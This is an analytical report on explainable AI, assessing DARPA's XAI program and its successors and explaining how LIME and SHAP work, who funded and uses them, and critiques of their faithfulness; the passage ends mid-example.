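Hu and colleagues compared two real models trained to find objects in drone images, which scored 30.8 and 25.9 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. The heat maps suggested that the better model recognised pedestrians mainly by their heads and feet, and the other by their torsos. Hu and colleagues did not test whether either habit caused failures on new kinds of images, so a tester would still not know which was safer. They also left open whether the quality of a heat map predicts a model's reliability, and warned that such maps can mislead and may not faithfully reflect the model.

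Kitware researchers included a more direct check in their other demonstration. Surveillance software that tracks people between cameras can confuse two who look alike, so the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell the pair apart and mapped the parts of the images it used, such as a shirt logo or different shoes. They then measured how inserting or deleting the highlighted regions affected the classifier, and compared the results with those for random maps. This tests whether the map is faithful to the separate classifier, but doesn't establish why the surveillance software confused the two people.

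### Testers are not operators

CDAO divides the testing of military AI into four kinds, and JATIC covers only the first.

| Kind of test | What it examines |
|---|---|
| AI model | The model and its data, measured on their own |
| Systems integration | Whether the model works reliably and securely inside a larger system |
| Human systems integration | Whether the system helps people understand a situation, decide and act |
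| Operational | Whether the system can carry out realistic missions against realistic adversaries |

JATIC's work on model testing started with software that classifies images or finds objects in them. A tester may look at a heat map long before the model reaches a military unit, and the person who relies on the model may never see one. The heat map can still help that person if it leads the tester to demand a better model or reject a bad one.

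This is close to what DARPA had in mind, since one of its two original examples of a user was a test operator. But that operator would assess a whole autonomous system, while the JATIC tester examines one component. DARPA's other example, the intelligence analyst, has no counterpart in JATIC.

CDAO's payments to Kitware are public, but they cover more than explanation software. The $1.7 million contract that Kitware announced in December 2023 was for software that simulates images taken with different camera settings, so that testers could check whether a model still worked. Kitware (2024) announced a further $2.2 million for both this software and XAITK.

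This is a transition by DARPA's definition, because a user is paying for the work to continue. XAITK-Saliency has clearly reached step 2 of the adoption scale, maintained software. It has a weaker claim to step 3, use by developers. CDAO offers its tools to testers across the government, and OpenTeams has built the library into a framework that runs tests and presents the results as slides. But none of these CDAO presentations or Kitware announcements identifies a military model tested with XAITK-Saliency, or a decision that changed as a result. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a guide for organizations preparing to use AI, recommends JATIC but gives no number of users. In Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024), moving the tools into "more operational environments" and increasing their use across the department are still goals.

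### Three prototypes

Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare, a medical equipment maker, on a system that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Military doctors care about collapsed lungs because they are a common battlefield injury. The system explains its answer by showing the radiologist other X-rays, some with a collapsed lung and some without. An algorithm models how a person learns from examples and chooses the X-rays that should best teach the radiologist why the system reached its decision.

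Turek reported a user study in which radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer more effectively than they could predict the condition itself. This is decent evidence that they had learned how the algorithm behaved, but not that they diagnosed better, because a radiologist may correctly expect the algorithm to classify a lung as healthy without knowing whether it is. Turek did not say how many radiologists took part or give results for a group without the examples.

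Carnegie Mellon's tool helps people find poisoned classifiers. An attacker can tamper with a model's training so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in an image, and then gives a wrong answer. The tool alters images until the model changes its output, and these alterations often resemble the hidden trigger. A person picks out a likely pattern, adds it to other images and checks whether the model fails on those too.

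This is one of the program's more convincing uses of an explanation, because the person can check it by testing whether a suspected trigger causes the failure. Turek reported that a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020, but he did not give the margin. The researchers also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model. The work was a collaboration with TrojAI, a program on tampered models run by the US intelligence community's research agency.

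Turek's July 2021 slides don't mention any hospital using the X-ray system or any agency using the poisoning tool in its regular work, which suggests that both were research prototypes when the program ended. Either could have come into use since. Intelligence or military agencies could also be using program software in secret, and the tampering detector is an obvious candidate given who collaborated on it.

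Charles River Analytics, whose team found the agent that had memorised its moves, made explanation a line of business. Its *Explainable AI*, a page for prospective customers, offers to add explanations to a client's system and lists several related projects. RELAX and EXTRA are meant to make reinforcement-learning agents easier to understand, and ALPACA to strengthen trust in machine learning. The Office of Naval Research sponsored another, DISCERN. The page doesn't date these projects or report that any is in service, so they are evidence of continued research funding but not of deployment.

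The company supports its offer with user studies that it says demonstrated "increased trust in the AI system". Its own researchers had reported, more usefully, that some participants distrusted the AI after a few failures and others learned when to avoid it. A customer should prefer users learning when to avoid the AI to a general rise in trust.

### Assured Autonomy

In its February 2018 budget request, DARPA called another program, Assured Autonomy, "an outgrowth from the Explainable Artificial Intelligence program". It gave Assured Autonomy $14.7 million for 2018 and asked for $18.0 million for 2019. Assured Autonomy can have owed little to the XAI program's results, though it could reasonably be listed as a successor. Fiscal year 2018 began five months after the XAI teams started work, and the budget request still listed their first prototypes as plans. In its announcement of Assured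 Autonomy, published by the electronics trade site I-Connect007, DARPA credited breakthroughs in autonomous cyber systems and formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification.

The two programs also offered different grounds for trusting a system. Assured Autonomy aimed to guarantee that a learning system, such as a driverless vehicle, would stay within safety limits, using proofs, simulation and checks during operation. An operator could rely on such a guarantee without understanding why the vehicle made a particular turn.

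The second half of the 2021 slides covers Turek's next topic, how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, such as those in which every option does harm. Turek proposed putting an AI system and a group of human decision-makers through the same scenarios and measuring how closely the AI's choices matched the range of theirs. This test also measures a system's behaviour rather than how well a user understands it.

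### The case for the program as field-building

A defender of the program could argue that deployed products are the wrong thing to count, because early research is risky and may justify its cost through the people it trains, the evaluation methods it develops and the programs that follow. In *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*, her April 2022 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, DARPA director Stefanie Tompkins described the agency's role as creating and demonstrating breakthrough technologies, and warned that some of its programs might fail (Tompkins, 2022).

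The program's stated purpose partly supports this defense. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes the goal as a portfolio of methods for future developers, and such a portfolio can be useful even if nobody deploys it.

People who worked on the program continued in the field. Kitware went from research participant to supplier of the Pentagon's testing tools. At Charles River Analytics, Michael Harradon worked on explanations for the DARPA project and on agents designed to be readable from the start, which he has applied to drone swarms. The effect of DARPA's money is much harder to determine, because these people might have taken up the subject without it.

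Evaluation methods are a better argument for the program. DARPA made machine-learning teams test explanations on people, and Oregon State's review process made users substantially better at finding an agent's flaws. Elliott's framework for testing how people work with AI shares some of the program's concerns, including users' mental models, over-trust and under-trust. But psychologists had already studied such problems in older kinds of automation, so CDAO may not have learned of them from DARPA.

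The defense is weaker when the program is judged by DARPA's other aims. In the 2018 budget request, DARPA said the program's work would be "demonstrated in next-generation autonomous and decision-support systems", and justified the spending on the grounds that people needed to feel confident enough to deploy AI. Trained researchers and better experiments could eventually contribute to that, but they are not the result DARPA offered in return for the money. Almost any research program trains people, so a funder who wants credit for doing so should at least count them and compare the program with other ways of spending the same amount.

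DARPA cites adoption when it can. In the same testimony, Tompkins reported that the chip designer Arm had worked with a DARPA hardware security program to build its protections into Arm's processor lines. It is therefore fair to ask for similar evidence from a program that DARPA justified with the adoption argument. The original problem also remains. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* describes a newer DARPA program, CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning. The article's stated reason is that machine learning alone is difficult to explain and verify, which slows its adoption in critical military applications.

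## LIME and SHAP: how they work, who paid for them and who uses them

The free attribution tools LIME and SHAP have spread much further than XAITK-Saliency, and neither came from the XAI program. Researchers at the University of Washington published LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017.

### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from a version of the adoption argument. Their method does not try to describe the whole model. Even a very complicated model may behave simply across a set of similar cases, so LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) looks only at the surroundings of the case that needs explaining. For a document, it works like this:

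1. List the words in the document. (For an image, LIME uses patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make thousands of altered copies, removing a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model, which simply adds up a score for each word, to the weighted results. Limit it to a small number of words, such as ten.

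The scores are the explanation. A positive score means the word pushed the model towards its answer, and a negative score means it pushed the model away from it.

LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises the sum of *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all the copies *z*, where *f* is the original model. The weight is *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / *σ*²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original input, and *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

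LIME doesn't use a model's internals, so it works on any model that a user can run repeatedly. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits of LIME. Removing patches of a picture will not reveal why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture. And if a model's behaviour is complicated even among very similar cases, no linear model will match it well, though the software can measure how poor the match is and report it to the user.

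They also tested whether the scores were faithful, using models simple enough that they knew which features each prediction depended on. LIME found more than 90% of those features. This is the right kind of test, but people mostly need explanations for much more complicated models, and later researchers found ways the scores can mislead.

### What LIME's first users did with it

One early experiment used a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

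The model's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A second model, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words, scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test. Anyone who chose by test score would have picked the worse model. Most of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who were not experts in machine learning, picked the better one after seeing explanations from both. Others improved the worse model by marking irrelevant words for deletion in three rounds of less than four minutes each.

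In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the model's predictions, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
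| Suggested snow as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the highlighted snow is the obvious cause, although the same students answered twice and a second look at the pictures may have helped some of them. The explanations lowered the students' trust to a more appropriate level.

### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that LIME and five other methods all explained a prediction by adding a score for each feature to a base value, so that the total equaled or approximated the model's output. The methods gave different scores. To decide what the scores should be, Lundberg and Lee used Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the features as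 the players and the prediction as the winnings.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Without either feature, its estimate is the average for all applicants, 0.20. For an applicant with a low income and large debts, adding only income raises the estimate to 0.30, adding only debt raises it to 0.50, and adding both raises it to 0.80. Together the two features add 0.60, but each one's share depends on which is added first.

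| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Debt first | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 |

SHAP reports the averages. Income gets 0.20 and debt 0.40, which sum to 0.60, exactly the distance between the baseline and the prediction.

With more features there are more orders to average over. The general formula for the score of feature *i* is:

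*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of features, and the sum covers every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. The second bracket is the change in the model's expected output when the value of *i* becomes known in addition to the values in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, that share is always one half, so the table uses simple averages.

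Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up scores in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline and the scores sum to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score cannot fall.

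The proof establishes how to divide the credit once the four numbers in the loan example are known, but someone still has to decide how to calculate the model's output without an applicant's income. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so a common solution is to substitute incomes from other applicants and average the outputs, as if income and debt were unrelated. The scores then depend on that assumption and on which applicants supply the replacement values.

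### How LIME differs on the same loan

LIME would usually give this applicant slightly different scores. Suppose it tries all four combinations equally often and gives a weight of 1 to the full application, 1/4 to each version with one feature removed, and 1/16 to the version with both removed. The best linear fit then starts at 0.07 and adds 0.26 for income and 0.46 for debt. These numbers sum to 0.79, slightly less than the model's 0.80. Other weights would change all three numbers, and Ribeiro and colleagues had no theory that singled out one set of weights as correct.

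Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME produces Shapley values when it uses a particular set of weights, and called this version Kernel SHAP. Much of SHAP is therefore LIME with better-justified weights. Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the cases where the model has every input and where it has none, which forces the fit to pass through 0.80 and 0.20. The other two cases get equal weights. The closest fit then predicts 0.40 instead of 0.30 for one and 0.60 instead of 0.50 for the other, and the scores are 0.20 and 0.40, as before.

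### The fast version for decision trees

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. With 30 features, there are more than a billion. Kernel SHAP avoids the full calculation by sampling combinations, so its scores are estimates that can vary from one run to the next.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced Tree SHAP, a shortcut for computing SHAP values in models that combine many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's debt exceeds a certain amount, until it reaches a number at the end of a branch. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees. If a test uses a feature that SHAP is treating as unknown, Tree SHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. It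 does this for all combinations of known and unknown features at once, by tracking what proportion of them would reach each end point.

The time needed to calculate SHAP values directly for a tree-based model grows with *T* × *L* × 2ᴹ, where *T* is the number of trees, *L* is the largest number of leaves in any tree and *M* is the number of features. Tree SHAP replaces 2ᴹ with *D*², where *D* is the depth of the deepest tree. It could explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

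The same paper gave people who already used tree models a reason to change how they ranked features. Lundberg and colleagues compared two small models of disease risk. The first predicted a high risk for patients with both a fever and a cough. The second was the same, except that a cough always added ten points. Cough mattered more in the second model, but three existing measures assigned it less importance there than in the first. Two of these measures were standard ways to rank features in popular software.

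They also extended SHAP to show when features interact. In the loan example, income alone adds 0.10, debt alone adds 0.30, and the remaining 0.20 appears only when the model is given both. Ordinary SHAP scores split that 0.20 equally between the two features, so the interaction isn't visible. A loan officer might well want to know that a low income matters much more for an applicant who also has large debts.

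*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) measured the time saved on a dataset of 3,939 kidney patients and 333 features. A general-purpose method would have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic scores and more than three years for the interactions. The speed mattered commercially because tree-based models are common. They often suit data in rows and columns, such as loan applications and medical records, better than neural networks do, and four of the five types of model most popular with data scientists involved trees.

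### Who paid

Ribeiro and colleagues credited awards from the Office of Naval Research and support from TerraSwarm, a research center in a semiconductor program that DARPA co-sponsored. Some DARPA money therefore helped pay for LIME, but it did not come from the XAI program. The LIME paper appeared in February 2016, six months before DARPA cited it in the XAI program's call for proposals and 15 months before the program's teams were due to start.

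Lundberg and Lee credited the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society, and did not mention DARPA. They released their SHAP paper in May 2017, the month DARPA's XAI program was due to begin. Both National Science Foundation research grants carry the code of the foundation's biological infrastructure division, and Lee worked in genome sciences as well as computer science. The money was probably for biology and medicine, but it also produced a general method for explaining models.

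Public money and a charity funded both methods, but a program dedicated to explainable AI did not. The XAI program may plausibly have helped the tools spread by drawing attention to the subject, but the dates rule out crediting it with more than that.

The basic idea also probably didn't depend on any single grant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used sampled Shapley values to explain predictions, and another group had independently proposed a nearly identical method, as Lundberg and Lee acknowledged. Lundberg and Lee's own contribution was to show how the existing methods were related, improve the calculation and release working code. Without them, researchers would probably still have had Shapley explanations, but perhaps not ones that a data scientist could compute in a fraction of a second.

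The researchers also knew each other. Ribeiro and colleagues thanked Lundberg for helpful discussions, and Lundberg and Lee thanked Ribeiro. Guestrin, one of LIME's inventors, and Tianqi Chen had written XGBoost, a very popular program for building tree models. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that the developers of XGBoost and its rival LightGBM had merged Tree SHAP into their code.

### Why the tools spread

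That merger probably did more to spread SHAP than the proof of its three properties. A company that used XGBoost could get SHAP scores for its existing model from software it had already installed, without paying for a license. To use one of the XAI program's combined models and interfaces, it would have had to replace a working model and train its staff.

LIME and SHAP also suit the way organizations develop models. A data scientist can train the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards, whereas using a model simple enough to read directly means making explanation a requirement from the start. Because LIME and SHAP are easy to add, their popularity is weak evidence of how much anyone values the explanations.

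### Mostly a tool for engineers

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organizations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the other 30 or so described how their organizations used them. Attributions were by far the most common explanations, and Shapley values were the most common attributions.

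Mostly engineers looked at the explanations, to check a model before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators did in the other three. The people affected by the decisions received none. On the adoption scale, these examples are good evidence that developers use explanations (step 3) and some evidence that operators see them (step 4). The interviewers did not compare decisions made with and without explanations, so the examples are no evidence for step 5.

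Most of the organizations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that promotes good practice in the field. They were probably more interested in explanation than the average company, so it is more striking that so few of their explanations reached the public.

The data scientists who had no explanation tools wanted them for similar purposes. They wanted to learn why a model failed on certain inputs and which features they could drop, and to be warned when changes in the data after the model's release affected its outputs. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated this last use in 2019 by identifying the features that were worsening the predictions of a hospital model that estimates how long procedures will take.

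Organizations kept explanations internal for several reasons. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some might have revealed private information about the people in the training data. Explanations also often surprised subject experts, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in its data. Organizations generally treated the experts' judgment as the standard and wanted explanations that matched it.

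This is a reasonable check on the model, because a surprising explanation is worth investigating. But it favors explanations that seem plausible. When an explanation and an expert disagree, the model may be wrong, the explanation may be unfaithful or the expert may be mistaken, and an engineer cannot tell which from the disagreement alone.

Some people wanted explainability for reasons other than understanding a model. One research scientist told the interviewers that it was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and at some organizations it had become a formality.

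### Lenders

These methods suit lending because the data come in tables and lenders often have to justify their decisions. Financial companies told Bhatt and colleagues that regulation required them to audit every model internally before using it, and the companies saw explanations as a way to check whether a model was sound. Explanations could therefore help get a model deployed even if no loan officer ever looked at them.

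One organization in the study, called Organization A, supplied Shapley explanations to lenders. After data scientists trained a model to the accuracy they wanted, risk analysts reviewed the explanations to check that the model relied on the features a person would use. Loan officers could also see the Shapley scores, and customer support staff could use them to answer questions, but applicants did not see them directly. Organization A had also tried LIME and found that its explanations often clashed with human intuition, though matching intuition is a test of plausibility, not faithfulness.

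Organization A expressed the scores as percentages. For the applicant in the loan example, debt would account for 67% of the decision and income for 33%. These figures are easy to read, but they leave out the baseline and the size of the change, so an applicant whose estimated risk rose from 0.20 to 0.26 could receive the same percentages as one whose risk rose from 0.20 to 0.80.

US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, often as short standard phrases called reason codes. SHAP scores are a convenient way to choose these codes. In our example, the lender would list debt first and income second. But the scores only account for the difference between the applicant's estimate and the average, so the applicant can't use them to work out how much debt to pay off to get the loan.

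The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports survey responses from 118 firms, collected with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms. Three-quarters of the firms used AI. Of those, 81% used some method of explanation, 72% used general rankings of feature importance and 64% used SHAP. More than half used at least three methods. Gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, accounted for 32% of all uses of AI, so the fast version of SHAP would have suited a large share of these firms' models.

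This is strong evidence that British financial firms routinely use SHAP. It does not show how much they rely on it, because a firm could answer yes after using SHAP on only one model. Explanation methods also had not given most firms a full understanding of their systems. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technology, and 34% reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies.

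### Cloud services

Amazon and Google built the same methods into the cloud services that companies rent to train and run models. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify includes a version of SHAP designed for large jobs. AWS's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot* lists auditing, debugging, building trust and supporting human decisions among the tool's uses. But AWS's *Model Explainability* describes the intended users as modelers, developers and "other internal stakeholders", much like the people Bhatt and colleagues found using explanations.

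Google's Vertex Explainable AI service offers three attribution methods, all based on Shapley values, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*. One estimates the values by sampling and works on any model, including trees. The other two are for neural networks. Google says attributions help users find problems in the data and remove features that a model does not need. It also warns, in *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair or of good quality.

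Both companies are now winding these services down. Google stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on March 16, 2026, and plans to shut it down a year later. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can keep using it, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Google recommends SHAP and LIME as alternatives, and Amazon includes SHAP among its replacements for Clarify, so the wind-downs are weak evidence that companies have lost interest in explanations.

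One likely reason for the closures is that few customers saw a need for a paid service when they could run the free software themselves. Another is that both companies have shifted their focus to generative AI. Google has also closed older tools for building text models and directed their users to its Gemini models, and Amazon's suggested replacements for Clarify include its service for evaluating generative models. Neither company has published how many customers used the explanation features, so the closures are better evidence about the market for paid explanation services than about how many people still use SHAP.

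## Are LIME and SHAP explanations faithful to the model?

Suppose a model's output is the value of feature 1. Feature 2 is a copy of feature 1, but the model doesn't use it. The baseline is 0, and for one applicant both features equal 1, so the output is 1. One common definition of SHAP credits each feature with 0.5, while another credits feature 1 with 1 and feature 2 with 0.

The definitions differ in how they handle a feature whose value is treated as unknown. Conditional SHAP infers its likely value from the known features. In this example, if feature 2 is 1, then feature 1 must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. Interventional SHAP sets feature 2 to 1 but leaves feature 1 at its baseline value, as if the two were unrelated, so the output stays at 0.

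| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores for features 1 and 2** | **0.5 and 0.5** | **1 and 0** |

In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. In the interventional column, feature 1 adds 1 in either order. The example is adapted from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), where each feature is 0 or 1 equally often. The baseline there is therefore 0.5, and the scores are 0.25 each with the conditional method and 0.5 and 0 with the interventional method.

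Interventional SHAP measures which inputs the model's calculation uses, while conditional SHAP measures which facts would help someone predict its output. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's neighbourhood, which matches ethnicity perfectly. Interventional SHAP gives ethnicity a score of zero. That is true of the calculation, but an auditor could conclude that the model treats ethnic groups alike. Conditional SHAP reveals the link by giving ethnicity half the credit, but the auditor could then conclude that the model uses ethnicity directly. An auditor who doesn't know which definition the software used can't tell which of these mistakes to guard against.

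Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations, but Kernel SHAP approximates them by treating the features as independent, which in effect computes an interventional version. Janzing and colleagues thought the interventional version should have been the definition. They also noted that SHAP's developers had changed its software for tree models to match the interventional approach, so an unchanged model's scores could depend on the software version.

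### Choosing a definition

SHAP's inventors and others replied to this criticism in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). They argued that neither definition is right in general and that the choice depends on the application.

For loans, they trained a linear model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of SHAP score and replaced the top ones, up to ten, with average values. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the other ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because a linear model's interventional score is exactly the effect of replacing a feature with its average. Still, the result shows why a score that credits features the model ignores is of little use to a rejected applicant.

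In a biology example, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40, because it also credited genes that the model had dropped in favour of similar ones. This is useful to a cancer researcher, who cares more about the disease than about one particular model. But Chen and colleagues concluded that interventional SHAP suits most explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model.

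That is a good answer for a user who knows both the question and the software's definition. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that many users know neither. Many of the data scientists in that research misunderstood what SHAP showed, yet used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

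Kumar and colleagues also argued that each definition has a serious fault of its own. Conditional scores depend on how many features the analyst includes. In the earlier loan example, income scored 0.20 and debt 0.40. Suppose the lender adds a copy of debt, such as the same amount in another currency. Their formulas then give conditional SHAP scores of 0.23 for income and 0.18 for each of the two debt features. The predictions are the same for every applicant, but a lender that reports the highest-scoring feature as the main reason for a rejection would now name income instead of debt.

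Interventional SHAP avoids this if the model ignores the copy, but it has to run the model on impossible cases. If a lender's model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, changing these separately creates applicants whose ratio doesn't match their debt and income. The model wasn't trained on such applicants, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet those outputs still affect the SHAP scores for real applicants.

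Researchers have proposed other definitions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), for example, accounts for which features cause others in the real world. This could settle how to share credit between a cause and its effect, but it requires causal knowledge that a lender may not have.

### Different runs and different methods

LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on random samples, so two runs can produce different scores for the same prediction. In the original loan example, a version of SHAP that used only one randomly chosen order of the two features would score income at either 0.10 or 0.30, although the exact value is 0.20. Martens and colleagues describe a hypothetical credit applicant for whom different features come out as important in two runs of SHAP.

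The usual remedy for scores that vary between runs is a stability check, which means increasing the number of samples until the scores stop changing. Krishna, Han and colleagues did this before comparing methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They settled on 3,000 altered copies per prediction for LIME on tabular data and 500 on text. On a dataset with seven features, they gave Kernel SHAP enough samples to cover all 128 feature combinations, which made its scores exact. More computing time can therefore largely remove instability between runs. But a stable score can still be wrong, because a stability check doesn't test whether the method calculates the right thing.

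Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in each input. They tested the methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of images, and found that the methods gave conflicting explanations.

- **Criminal defendants:** the data covered 4,937 people and seven features. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some of the people.
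- **News articles:** the researchers compared the top 11 words from each method. For most pairs, fewer than one word in ten held the same rank in both lists.
- **Images:** LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when scoring whole regions of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two of the gradient methods, scoring individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being unfaithful. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to one input, while SHAP compares a case with a baseline, so both can be correct and still rank the features differently. But people read the results as answers to the same question. One data scientist told the researchers about a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

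In interviews with 25 data scientists, 22 said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between methods. In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two conflicted. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method in 7%.

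Their reasons had little to do with faithfulness. In about a third of cases, people cited a method's theory or publication date. In another third, they said an explanation matched their intuition, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. Krishna and colleagues also asked about daily work, but only 14 people answered. Twelve of them (86%) described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of settling disagreements, and the other two tried to measure fidelity.

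*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could spare users some confusion, and a model that is easier to explain consistently may be worth having. But two methods can share the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that their explanations are faithful to the model.

### What a SHAP score cannot guarantee

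People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant may want to know whether to reduce a debt, and an engineer whether a hospital's watermark affects a diagnosis. SHAP scores can mislead them, as Kumar and colleagues showed with a simple example. A model's output is 2 − (*x* − 1)², and its average output is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, so SHAP gives *x* a score of +2. That person might increase *x* in the hope of a higher output, but 2 is the maximum, so any change to *x* would lower it.

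Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to methods whose scores are complete and linear. Scores are complete if, with the baseline, they sum to the prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They are linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties but LIME does not, so the theorem does not cover LIME.

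The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the value in question, and some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any given way near this case and to follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and for them SHAP scores are informative.

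Under these conditions, take any two ways the model might behave near the case, such as rising or falling as debt increases. Any rule for telling them apart from the scores alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of correctly identifying a falling model, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly identifying a rising one. Flipping a coin instead of using the scores gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

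The proof works because SHAP compares an applicant with other people. Changing the model's outputs for very different people changes the average, so the applicant's score can take any value while the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same. For example, if debt is the only feature and two models both output 0.5 for the applicant and 0.2 on average, both SHAP scores are 0.3, even if one model's output rises with debt at that point and the other's falls.

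This is a worst-case result, so it might not hold for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 cases from each and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the scores could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better than guessing on tables, but no method did on images.

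These results are a strong reason not to use SHAP scores as advice to applicants. They are weaker evidence about the tree models that many lenders use, because the experiments didn't include tree models and the theorem's assumptions, as stated, don't cover a tree's stepwise output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs to see how the output changes. For example, a lender can enter a smaller debt to see whether its decision would change. Suppose an engineer wants to detect whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials would catch such an effect 92% of the time. Checking ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 trials, because the effect may appear only for certain combinations.

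### High scores for features that make no difference

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) criticizes the feature rankings SHAP gives even when its values are calculated exactly. Its example is a model with four features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

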